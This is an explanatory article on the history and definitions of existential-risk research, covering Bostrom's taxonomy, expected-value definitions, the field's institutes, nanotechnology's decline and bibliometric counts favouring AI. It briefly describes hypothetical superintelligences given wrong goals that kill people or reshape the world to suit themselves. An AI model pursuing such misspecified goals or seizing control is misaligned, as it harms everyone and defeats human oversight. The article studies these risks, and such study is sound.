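# Existential risk from emerging technologies as a research field, and why artificial general intelligence became central to it

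## What counts as an existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another disaster that would permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could become. Since about 2002, a small research field has treated such risks as a single subject. Its researchers study asteroids and nuclear war, but they focus on emerging technologies, which are still being developed or are only foreseen, and whose mature abilities and effects nobody yet knows. Examples include engineered viruses and molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines that might copy themselves. Molecular nanotechnology came first on the field's founding list of sudden extinction risks.

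Artificial intelligence has since become the field's most studied subject, and work on it often refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. An AGI is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. An AGI might match a competent professional at most tasks and still fall well short of superintelligence.

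### The definition of 2002

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Existential Risks* (2002) applied it to any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks into six categories according to their scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A global risk affects all of humankind and its successors. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it. A terminal harm either kills its victims or cripples them permanently, so that they can no longer live anything like the life they hoped for.

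| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A thief steals your car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

The meaning of "terminal" explains why the definition covers more than extinction. Bostrom's examples of terminal harms to one person included severe brain damage and a lifetime in prison, along with death. A prisoner for life survives but loses most of what that life could have held. Permanent tyranny or stagnation would do the same to humankind. The harm must be permanent. Bostrom classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, as endurable global risks because humanity could eventually recover from them, and he added that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. Many of the people caught up in such events would suffer a terminal harm. The essay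 *Endgame Philosophy* objects to this distinction, arguing that genocide fits Bostrom's own definition because its perpetrators try to remove some ways of being human from the earth for good.

Bostrom wrote "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than "humanity". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) supports a phrase of this kind by pointing out that *Homo sapiens* might evolve into another species, or give way to successors it created, without any great loss, provided the successors were intelligent and sentient too. Humanity will also die out some day whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy. People can only hope to prevent an early end, and in a 2013 version of his definition Bostrom wrote of "premature extinction".

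Bostrom added probability to the grid as a third dimension. He meant subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person believes something given their evidence. His example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom counted the test as the first man-made existential risk because the people who had to decide could not rule the disaster out. On this view, a risk depends partly on what people know, so a good calculation can remove it.

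An existential catastrophe is the disaster itself, and an existential risk is the chance that it will happen. Writers often confuse the two. A post for Convergence Analysis, an organisation that works on existential risk, cites a paper that assumes each pandemic has a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Taken literally, the figure makes little sense, because any global pandemic carries some risk of extinction. It presumably refers to the chance of extinction.

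### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes according to how things end. Three rely on posthumanity, an idea from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. A posthuman civilisation has gone far beyond those limits.

A bang is sudden extinction, either accidental or deliberate. A terrorist might release a virus that spreads unnoticed for a long time and then kills most of the people carrying it. Programmers might give a superintelligence the wrong goal. In Bostrom's example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it kills that person in the process of turning all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device.

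In a crunch, people survive but never reach posthumanity. A collapsed civilisation might be unable to rebuild because earlier generations had used up the most easily extracted coal, oil and ores. A world government might stop technological progress and then use advanced surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. The technical obstacles to posthumanity might also be too great. Bostrom thought a crunch much less likely than a bang.

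A shriek is a posthuman world that contains only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. One of Bostrom's examples involves an "upload", a computer copy of a human mind. An upload that could run faster and redesign itself might become superintelligent while everyone else stayed at roughly the human level. It might then arrange the world to suit itself. A small group that controlled the first superintelligence could do the same.

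In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses the things that people value. In one scenario Bostrom described, digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so evolution among them would run far faster than biological evolution. Minds that devoted some of their resources to play, or to anything else that brought no competitive gain, would lose ground to minds that devoted everything to growth, and the winners might not be conscious. He thought the only remedy might be a single authority at the highest level that could offset this advantage, for instance by taxing minds that had no such pursuits.

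Because the classes describe outcomes, one cause can appear in several of them. A badly programmed superintelligence causes a bang if it kills everyone, and a shriek if it keeps a posthuman world going to serve its faulty goals. A repressive world government can cause a crunch or a shriek. Under this scheme, humanity would also suffer an existential disaster, a crunch, if it never developed advanced technology. Bostrom acknowledged that identifying a shriek requires some view of what is desirable. Critics have emphasized this point, and *Democratising Risk* argues that a definition based on lost value ties the field to the values of one group.

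### A dictatorship that lasts 500 years

Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world, rules it by mass surveillance for 500 years and then falls, after which civilisation recovers completely. Researchers can agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether this was an existential catastrophe.

If "existential risk" covers extinction alone, an inescapable regime that leaves people alive does not count as an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, see some merit in this simple definition, and they recommend the phrase "extinction risk" wherever a writer means extinction. They argue against stopping there with the example of an inescapable regime that lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last people die. On the simple definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, although the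 regime did most of the damage when it took power.

Under the 2002 definition, the 500-year regime is endurable for the same reason as the ten-year Reich. However, Bostrom left open whether a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people now alive. If it must, then without life extension or widespread cryonics (the freezing of bodies for later revival), even a smooth transition to posthumanity in eighty years would come too late, and a delay of five centuries certainly would.

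The larger difficulty is that people can reach this verdict only in hindsight, since nobody living through the takeover knows that the regime will fall. Cotton-Barratt and Ord discuss a dictatorship from which humanity has only a slight chance of escape. Denying that the takeover is an existential catastrophe seems wrong, since people have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent other existential catastrophes. But if people call it one and humanity then escapes, the loss turns out not to have been permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore count an event as an existential catastrophe if it destroys a "large fraction" of the future's expected value.

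Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A one in ten chance of winning £50 has an expected value of £5. In the dictatorship example, suppose a free future is worth 100 units and a permanent dictatorship is worth nothing, ignoring the value of the lost centuries. If the chance of ever escaping is 1 per cent, the takeover reduces expected value from 100 to 1. It is therefore an existential catastrophe, even though the regime later falls. The fall raises expected value from about 1 to about 100, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe. If the chance of escape had been 60 per cent, the takeover would have reduced expected value only to 60 and might not have qualified as an existential catastrophe.

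Greaves gives the test an exact form. An event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

E[*V*, *p*] − E[*V*, *p*<sub>C</sub>] > α (E[*V*, *p*] − E[*V*, *p*<sub>X</sub>])

Here E stands for expected value and *V* for the value of each possible future. The letter *p* stands for the probabilities before the event, *p*<sub>C</sub> for the probabilities given that *C* happens, and *p*<sub>X</sub> for those given that humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The left side is the expected value lost if *C* happens, and the bracket on the right is the expected value lost if humanity goes extinct. The "large fraction" is α, which Greaves suggests setting at 90 per cent, though she would accept 50. A takeover that left a 30 per cent chance of escape would reduce expected value by 70 of the 100 units, which meets the lower threshold but not the higher one.

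The result also depends on which kind of probability the formula uses. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind. But Greaves notes that if the laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future always had a probability of 1 at the level of fundamental physics. In that case the regime was certain to fall in year 500, and the takeover never meant losing more than 500 years. One reply is to use the chances found in ordinary descriptions of large-scale events, such as President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even". Greaves leans instead towards evidential probabilities, which are those an observer's evidence supports.

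Evidential probabilities can make a discovery count as an existential catastrophe even though it changes only what people believe. If the regime's subjects found documents in year 200 that seemed to prove it could never fall, their estimate of the future's value would drop sharply, so the discovery would count as a catastrophe under the usual way of updating probabilities. Greaves would avoid this by calculating *p*<sub>C</sub> with counterfactual imaging, which considers only what an event causes and ignores what it reveals. The discovery is then evidence of a catastrophe that happened 200 years earlier. That seems the better answer, though Greaves does not regard the point as settled.

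Ord (2020) later returned to the language of potential in *The precipice*, defining an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted by Convergence Analysis). He sorts such catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form. Under this definition, a catastrophe need not involve any suffering at the time. Irrevocably giving up further technological progress could qualify, and Ord compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child.

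Ord's wording is ambiguous about the 500-year regime. He includes cases with "some remote chance of recovery", so a takeover with a 1 per cent chance of escape seems to count. But he also means the loss to be permanent, and this one was not. The answer depends largely on the word "potential", which Ord deliberately left without a precise definition. Greaves argues that if it refers to the best future still possible, a takeover with any chance of escape, however small, destroys almost none of humanity's potential. If unlikely futures count for less, the definition becomes equivalent to one based on expected value.

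A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a global scale, from which humanity might recover. The 500-year dictatorship fits this loose definition, but researchers who want a number usually count deaths, and a common threshold is a tenth of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people today. A pandemic that killed a billion people in three years would meet that threshold even if civilisation had rebuilt itself within a few decades, while a regime that kept order by surveillance and killed few of its subjects would not. The definitions based on potential or expected value can reverse this result, because they exclude the pandemic if recovery was likely from the start and include the regime if escape was unlikely. Researchers who count deaths have good reason to study pathogens, or food supplies after a nuclear war. Those who count lost potential also have to study surveillance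 technology and the question of who would control the first superintelligence, even in scenarios where nobody dies.

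## How separate warnings became one field

For most of the twentieth century, people who warned that humanity might destroy itself each focused on one danger, usually the one they knew best. Physicists wrote about nuclear weapons, and biologists about pesticides or population growth. A few writers began to treat these dangers, along with others that were still hypothetical, as a single problem only around 2000.

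### One hazard at a time

The idea that humans could die out is fairly recent. In Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, the writer Thomas Moynihan distinguishes extinction, which has no purpose and leaves no one behind, from the religious apocalypse, which happens for a reason and usually leaves conscious life going on somewhere else. Extinction was also hard to imagine because, according to *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), most scientists doubted that species died out at all until the French zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Even then, until after the Second World War, the only thing scientists agreed could kill everyone was the slow running down of the universe.

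Nuclear weapons led scientists to warn that humanity might destroy itself. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and two years later they put the Doomsday Clock on its cover, set at seven minutes to midnight. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists issued a manifesto on the hydrogen bomb. The group, which included Hermann Muller, who had discovered that radiation causes genetic mutations, particularly feared fallout. They wrote that, according to the best authorities, "a war with H-bombs might possibly put an end to the human race", killing a minority quickly and everyone else slowly through disease. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957. In *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, Beard and Bronson (2023) credit these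 meetings with helping to prepare the way for the test ban treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

By the early 1980s some scientists feared smoke from a nuclear war more than fallout. They expected burning cities to send soot into the stratosphere, where it would block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide, and many survivors of the war would starve. The atmospheric scientist Richard Turco named this "nuclear winter". The idea seemed more believable after 1980, when Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that dust from an asteroid impact had blocked the sun and killed the dinosaurs. The astronomer Carl Sagan, already famous from television, modelled nuclear winter with four colleagues for the journal *Science*, but he told the public first, in the Sunday magazine *Parade* in October 1983. Critics disliked the publicity and the models,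 which looked primitive even then. Researchers still disagree about how much a limited nuclear war would cool the planet.

Beard and Bronson think this may be the most direct influence that scientists' concern about existential risk has had on policy. They cite Mikhail Gorbachev, who told Ronald Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation. That is a single remark, and they accept that politicians and the end of the Cold War played a large part in the arms treaties of those years.

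Environmental warnings appeared alongside the nuclear ones. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) warned about pesticides, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report for the Club of Rome, used the first computer models of the whole world's population, industry and resources. Beard and Torres call these concerned scientists' usual method "etiological", meaning that it traces a chain from a single cause to a disaster, such as from war to firestorms to soot to famine. The method suits a specialist who wants to alert the public, but it gives a virologist and an atmospheric physicist little reason to talk to each other. Isaac Asimov described the whole range of possible disasters in *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979), but no field grew out of his book.

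### From Leslie and Joy to the Foresight talk

The philosopher John Leslie came closer with *The End of the World* (1996), a survey of the ways humanity might die out. He included what he called risks from philosophy, such as the doctrines that it is wrong to have children or that only reducing suffering matters, because someone who held such a view might want humanity to end. Leslie also defended the doomsday argument, which uses statistical reasoning to conclude that people underestimate the chance of early extinction.

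In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the magazine *Wired*. Joy thought some emerging technologies were too dangerous to develop, and he proposed "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Transhumanists found his proposal hard to accept because they were counting on the same technologies to extend life and improve the human mind. Beard and Torres think the field grew out of this difficulty. People who considered a technology both dangerous and necessary had to work out how to develop it safely, whereas those who agreed with Joy could campaign against it.

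Bostrom belonged to the transhumanist group. He had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 (Ough 2025, *The Misfit Prodigy*), and he took part in an online community called the Extropians. Its other members included the self-taught AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the engineer Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of molecular nanotechnology. Drexler had founded the Foresight Institute, and Bostrom presented an early version of his paper on existential risks at a Foresight gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he announced the written version to the institute's readers, said that the paper gave particular attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology, and wondered whether it might become a Foresight white paper.

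Bostrom's paper, published in 2002, drew the earlier warnings together. It thanked both Leslie and Joy, and complained that scholars had done more work on the life of the dung fly than on existential risks. Bostrom argued that the dangers Leslie and Joy had described shared features that made ordinary ways of managing risk useless. Societies have learned to live with fires and epidemics by trial and error, but nobody can learn from an extinction. A country that reduces the risk also protects every other country and all future generations, so each government is tempted to leave the cost to others. These points apply equally to a virus, a bomb and a machine, which gave specialists in each a reason to exchange ideas.

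A year later the astronomer Martin Rees brought the subject to a much wider public with *Our Final Century*, which covered AI, biological weapons, nanotechnology and high-energy physics experiments. He put the odds that "our present civilization on earth" would survive to 2100 at no better than fifty-fifty. Humanity might recover from the collapse of that civilisation, so this was not an estimate of existential risk. Beard and Torres see little scientific value in the number, but say it attracted attention from scholars as well as the public.

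### Three waves

Beard and Torres date the field from Bostrom's 2002 paper and divide its history up to 2020 into three waves, each with its own values and methods. Both work in the field and are critical of parts of it.

Transhumanists led the first wave. They wanted humanity to survive so that it could go on to something much greater. Beard and Torres say the transhumanists combined this hope with total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most well-being, however many people share it. The 2002 paper is plainly transhumanist, since it defines three of its four classes of disaster in terms of posthumanity. The utilitarianism is clearer in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The early researchers borrowed the concerned scientists' etiological approach and added statistical arguments like Leslie's.

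The second wave came with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund ways to do the most good per unit of money or time. It took shape from 2009, when the philosopher Toby Ord helped start Giving What We Can, whose members give a tenth of their income to effective charities. Effective altruists began with global poverty, but many moved on to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. They could care about extinction without being transhumanists. They brought the field money, recruits and a habit of calculating expected value, which is why Beard and Torres place Cotton-Barratt and Ord's 2015 definition in this wave. When Beard and Torres wrote, longtermist effective altruists made up a large portion of the field's scholars, perhaps a majority.

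Researchers from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy started the third wave. Beard and Torres trace it to a 2014 paper by Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh, who asked how much environmental change human societies could absorb before suffering irreversible harm. This group pays more attention to weaknesses in food supplies, governments and other systems than to single triggers, and many of its members reject the idea that people should maximise future value. The lawyer and researcher Karin Kuhlemann has accused the field of preferring "sexy" risks, which arrive suddenly, fit neatly into a discipline and appeal to pride in human ingenuity. She wants more work on slow, untidy problems such as soil erosion and overpopulation.

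The scheme is a useful guide to where the field's people and money came from, but it is less useful for sorting individuals. Beard and Torres warn against using it that way because the waves overlap and many scholars have moved between them. Rees wrote as a concerned scientist in 2003, then co-wrote one of the third wave's main papers in 2018. Bostrom wrote the first wave's founding paper, made the second wave's best-known expected value calculations, and later published a classification that Beard and Torres discuss under the third.

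### The institutes

Most of the dates below come from Beard and Torres.

| Founded | Body | Where or by whom |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Eliezer Yudkowsky, United States |
| 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute (closed 2024) | Nick Bostrom, University of Oxford |
| 2011 | Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | Seth Baum, United States |
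| 2012 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | University of Cambridge |
| 2014 | Future of Life Institute | United States |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | University of California, Berkeley |
| 2018 | Global Priorities Institute | Hilary Greaves, University of Oxford |

The exception is the Singularity Institute, which Beard and Torres say Yudkowsky founded in 2005. The usual date is 2000, which would make an organisation devoted to AI older than the paper that gave the field its name. But the early date does not show that the field began with fear of AI, because Yudkowsky at first belonged to an optimistic branch of transhumanism that hoped to bring about rapid growth in machine intelligence. The histories also disagree about the Doomsday Clock. Beard and Torres say it moved to five minutes to midnight in 1949, while Beard and Bronson say three, although SJ Beard co-wrote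 both accounts. Three is the safer figure because Bronson was head of the *Bulletin* when her chapter came out.

The Future of Humanity Institute began with a gift of more than £70 million that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, made to the University of Oxford in 2005. A small part of it paid for a few researchers for three years. According to Ough, they worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, including an EU-funded project on improving cognition, and less on extinction than the institute's later reputation suggests. Sandberg and Bostrom also wrote about what it would take to copy a human brain onto a computer. Work on catastrophes went on at the same time, and in 2008 Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays on asteroids, nuclear war, totalitarianism, advanced nanotechnology and other threats.

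When the institute closed on 16 April 2024, after 19 years, the study of existential risk no longer depended on it. In a statement on its website, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had housed it.

### The order of dangers in 2002

Bostrom listed the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of how probable he thought each was. He offered the order tentatively, as a basis for discussion.

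| Rank | Cause of sudden extinction | One of Bostrom's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Attack looks easier than defence |
| 2 | Nuclear war | Nobody can be sure that some people would survive |
| 3 | Shutdown of a simulation | People may be living in a computer simulation that someone could switch off |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | Its makers might give it the wrong goal by mistake |
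| 5 | Genetically engineered pathogen | A virus could combine a long delay with high mortality |
| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology | Careful engineering can prevent most accidents |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | Nobody has thought of every danger |
| 8 | Physics disasters | Experiments might show that current theory is wrong |
| 9 | Natural disease | Travel and city life help infections to spread |
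| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | The risk is real but very small |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | Technology may be able to stop it in time |

The case for ranking nanotechnology first among the risks began with a machine the size of a bacterium that could copy itself and feed on dirt or other organic matter. If released, such machines might eat or poison the biosphere, or block out the sun. Bostrom thought it would be considerably easier to build one than to build a worldwide defence against it, so there would probably be a period in which anyone with the technology could destroy everything. Governments would struggle to police the technology because, unlike nuclear weapons, it would not need rare isotopes or large factories.

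Even a working defence against terrorists would leave the danger of war between states. Bostrom cited an argument that a nanotechnology arms race would be less stable than the nuclear one had been. Each side would have strong reasons to build faster than its rival and, in a crisis, to strike first.

By comparison, the entry on superintelligence was a single paragraph. Bostrom returned to machine intelligence elsewhere in the paper, but he used nanotechnology as his worked example of a technology so dangerous that states might have to use force to contain it. His audience at Foresight may partly explain the emphasis, but the arguments do not depend on that audience, and they persuaded people outside it.

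The order of Bostrom's list does not match the strength of the evidence. Pathogens came fifth, yet they were the only emerging technology on it for which he could point to a laboratory accident. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice had produced a strain of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated animals and half of the vaccinated ones. Bostrom put self-copying nanomachines first, although nobody had built anything like one, based on a judgement about what mature technology would be able to do.

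### Why nanotechnology lost its place

In 2020, Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI and about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. Hear This Idea's reprint of his estimates does not list nanotechnology separately.

Drexler's ideas drew early doubts about whether they could work at all. *Engines of Creation* (1986) described tiny mobile "assemblers" that would bond atoms into almost any stable pattern. Drexler later emphasized a design now called atomically precise manufacturing, in which a fixed factory, perhaps small enough for a desktop, moves reactive molecules along and joins them in a programmed order. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) claimed that such a system could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (a little less than three hours), and that production systems could double their own capital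 stock in the same time. At that rate, one factory could become about 400 within a day if the materials lasted.

Drexler's most prominent critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, who debated him in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley argued that to put one atom in place, an assembler would have to control all the atoms around it, and that its "fingers", made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms they held. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that the enzymes in living cells already assemble molecules precisely without them. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or a silicon crystal.

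The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, reviewed the subject twelve years later in *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015). None of the people it interviewed suggested that the exchange had settled whether the technology was feasible. The review also covers two official assessments. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, was dismissive and reported that it had found no peer-reviewed work to suggest that machines of this kind were possible. However, its discussion was only two pages long, relied on very few sources and seemed to be about the older idea of assemblers. The US National Academy of Sciences discussed the subject in four pages in 2006. Its committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but it thought nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of such systems, and it recommended funding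 experiments that might help to find out.

Meanwhile, Drexler himself was trying to dispel fears of the best-known nanotechnology disaster, "grey goo", in which self-copying machines escape and consume everything. "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", which he published in June 2004 with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that manufacturers did not need self-copying machines and that systems without self-replication would be simpler and more efficient. The Foresight Institute's press release, *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), promoted the paper as an answer to an "overactive fear". In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that talk of runaway machines had spoiled public debate and drawn attention away from serious issues, including strategic competition.

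This argument applied to accidents, since nobody is likely to release a self-copying machine by mistake if nobody needs one to make useful goods. A government or terrorist who wanted one as a weapon could still try to build it, and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* still listed grey goo as unlikely but possible. Bostrom had already ranked accidents sixth in 2002, partly because engineers could do without self-replication. Phoenix and Drexler therefore strengthened a point he had already taken into account, and did little to weaken the case for the danger he had ranked first. Their paper probably hurt the topic's public profile more, since grey goo was the part most people had heard of.

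Progress in the laboratory was also slow. Scientists could move single atoms with a scanning microscope, as IBM's researchers did to spell out the company's name, and they could fold DNA into chosen shapes, but neither technique amounted to a programmable factory. Drexler favoured starting with soft biological materials and progressing to hard machines. The physicist Richard Jones told Open Philanthropy that it was completely unclear how anyone would make that transition, although he could not rule it out. Philip Moriarty, another physicist, preferred using microscopes and expected that approach to work with only a few materials.

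Drexler and Phoenix had the shortest timelines of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed. They suggested that a form of atomically precise manufacturing powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. A decade has passed without it, but the investment and agreement never came. The field has not moved far. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes a technology still in its early stages, with a literature dominated by older, speculative papers.

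Funders and advisers then had to decide whether more people should study atomically precise manufacturing. Open Philanthropy thought that the technology, if it arrived, would make it much easier to develop new weapons and to produce them quickly and cheaply from a very small industrial base. But it could not tell whether speeding up the technology would do more good than harm, and it doubted that policy research would achieve much while experts disagreed about whether the technology was possible.

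The careers organisation 80,000 Hours came to a similar view. In its profile *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, Hilton (2022) found that hardly anyone was trying to shape the technology, which would normally count in favour of working on it. But there was also little investment in building it, which made the problem less urgent. The organisation rated the subject "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities.

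These verdicts were not independent. In a copy of its profile shared with effective altruists, 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the profile drew largely on two earlier documents, including Open Philanthropy's report. Open Philanthropy had called its own work a "shallow investigation" and had not carefully weighed the technical arguments. The circle of people was also small. Nick Beckstead, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, took part in the interview with Phoenix for the review, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014).

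### Keeping and losing researchers

Nanotechnology dropped down the list even though scientists had not shown it to be impossible. Open Philanthropy knew of no generally accepted proof that it was possible or impossible, and most of the people it interviewed found some form of the technology plausible in principle. The drop also does not match the timing of the published doubts. Smalley, the Royal Society and the National Academy had all published theirs by 2006, but participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford still gave nanotechnology weapons a median 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction this century, the same as superintelligent AI.

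The larger change came from AI. As machine learning advanced in the early 2010s, Bostrom and his colleagues spent more of their time on it and largely wound down their work on human enhancement. He had been writing a book about catastrophic risks in general, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). Drexler had joined the institute by then and stayed until it closed, so nanotechnology had an advocate there. Sandberg has described the institute's habit of picking a neglected topic, showing that progress was possible, attracting able people to it and moving on once the work could continue without the institute. AI risk went through all of these stages, but nanotechnology never got past the second because nobody could show much progress.

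In 2002 the dangers from AI and atomically precise manufacturing were both speculative and depended on machines that did not exist. They later differed in what researchers could do beyond reading the founding arguments. People who worried about AI could soon run experiments on real systems. Researchers at the Oxford institute were among the first to do such work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Someone who worried about atomically precise manufacturing could refine Drexler's calculations or write policy for a device that might never work. Heavy corporate investment also made the AI problem look urgent, while the lack of investment in nanotechnology was a sensible reason to put off working on it.

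Research attention is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a mature technology would be. Researchers tend to choose subjects by how near a technology seems and how much they can do about it now. Those are reasonable grounds, but neglect tends to continue. When few people study a risk, new reviewers have to rely on old papers and on one another, as happened with atomically precise manufacturing, and they have little chance of finding a reason to change their minds. Bostrom's worry that attack would be easier than defence has had no real answer since 2002, but most researchers no longer expect to need one soon.

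## How much of the research is about AI

By a rough count, AI is the most studied subject among publications that use the phrase "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, counted these publications up to July 2024 and found that about a quarter of those in a typical year focus on AI, with climate change a close second. It is harder to defend the claim that AGI in particular is the most studied subject. AI would probably not rank first across all research on dangers to humanity, because people who study climate change or nuclear war often use neither phrase.

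### Sorting 3,437 documents

Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, and found 3,437 documents that contained either phrase in the title, abstract or, where available, full text. Many had nothing to do with the fate of humanity, since writers also use "existential risk" for a threat to one industry or one patient.

The researchers sorted the documents using bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. A shared reference counts for less when more documents cite it. If 100 documents in the collection cite *The precipice*, that reference adds a hundredth of a point to the link between any two of them, while a reference that only two documents cite adds half a point. This prevents a few famous books from making all the documents look alike.

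A program then grouped strongly linked documents into clusters. About half of the collection dropped out at this stage, mostly because those documents shared few or no references with the rest, but sometimes because OpenAlex had recorded their references wrongly. The nine researchers read the remaining titles and abstracts and removed eight clusters that a majority of the researchers considered irrelevant. After a closer reading, they removed three small clusters that contained very few relevant documents. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters. Besides AI and climate change, the clusters cover foundational texts, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnology. Nanotechnology, which headed Bostrom's list in 2002, has no cluster of its own.

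The literature grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, although these figures still include some irrelevant documents. The total dipped in 2020, when work on pandemics increased but every other cluster shrank or stayed level. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers had turned to COVID-19.

They also write that the field's attention to AI has intensified over time, but their own counts show little sign of it. Foundational and governance texts dominated until about 2010, and since then each cluster's share has stayed fairly steady. The main changes they report are a decline in governance, the burst of work on pandemics, and the appearance of food security as a topic in 2015. AI research seems to have grown roughly as fast as the whole field. That would mean AI already had a large share before *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, although the early shares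 are based on very few documents.

The foundational cluster shares the most references with the AI and climate clusters. Jehn and colleagues attribute the AI overlap to the early scholars, many of whom worried about advanced AI and cited research on it when they set out the field's basic ideas. Anyone who learns the general theory therefore reads a good deal about AI. Nearly all the other clusters also discuss AI, but not always as a threat to humanity. For instance, one paper in the pandemics cluster examines how biased AI systems could worsen inequalities in health care during COVID-19.

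### Why nuclear war has no cluster

Nuclear war prompted the first scientific warnings about human extinction, but it does not form a cluster. Researchers had studied it for decades before Bostrom introduced his term, and already had their own community and vocabulary. The count includes a simulation of harvests after a nuclear war only if the paper contains one of the two phrases. The same problem probably explains why ecosystem collapse is missing. Asteroids are missing too, perhaps because research has shown that a large impact is unlikely any time soon.

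AI risk had no such older research field. Jehn and colleagues point out that dangers discussed mainly in the past two decades are more likely to carry the field's labels. Part of AI's lead therefore comes from the search terms. Other institutions rank the risks differently. Jehn and colleagues cite a study by Boyd and Wilson, who searched the United Nations digital library for mentions of existential hazards and found that 69 per cent concerned nuclear war.

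The climate cluster is incomplete for a similar reason. It mostly covers what global catastrophic risk researchers think about climate change and omits much of what climate scientists and economists have written about extreme outcomes. A search that included all of that work might well put climate change ahead of AI.

### Two other ways of counting

Other researchers have reached very different totals. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for two international bodies, searched the commercial databases Scopus and Web of Science for each phrase, an analysis they call crude. Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues (2020), in *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*, used a much wider set of terms and asked volunteers to decide which results belonged.

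| Count | Database | Search terms | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jehn and colleagues | OpenAlex, to July 2024 | Either phrase, in full texts where available | 3,437 found, 1,105 kept |
| Sundaram and Mani | Scopus, to 2024 | Each phrase separately | 455 for existential risk, 131 for global catastrophic risk |
| Sundaram and Mani | Web of Science, to 2024 | Each phrase separately | 244 for existential risk, 76 for global catastrophic risk |
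| Shackelford and colleagues | Scopus, to August 2018 | 29 terms, including "human extinction" and "doomsday" | 12,635 found, 2,313 of the 10,001 checked judged relevant |

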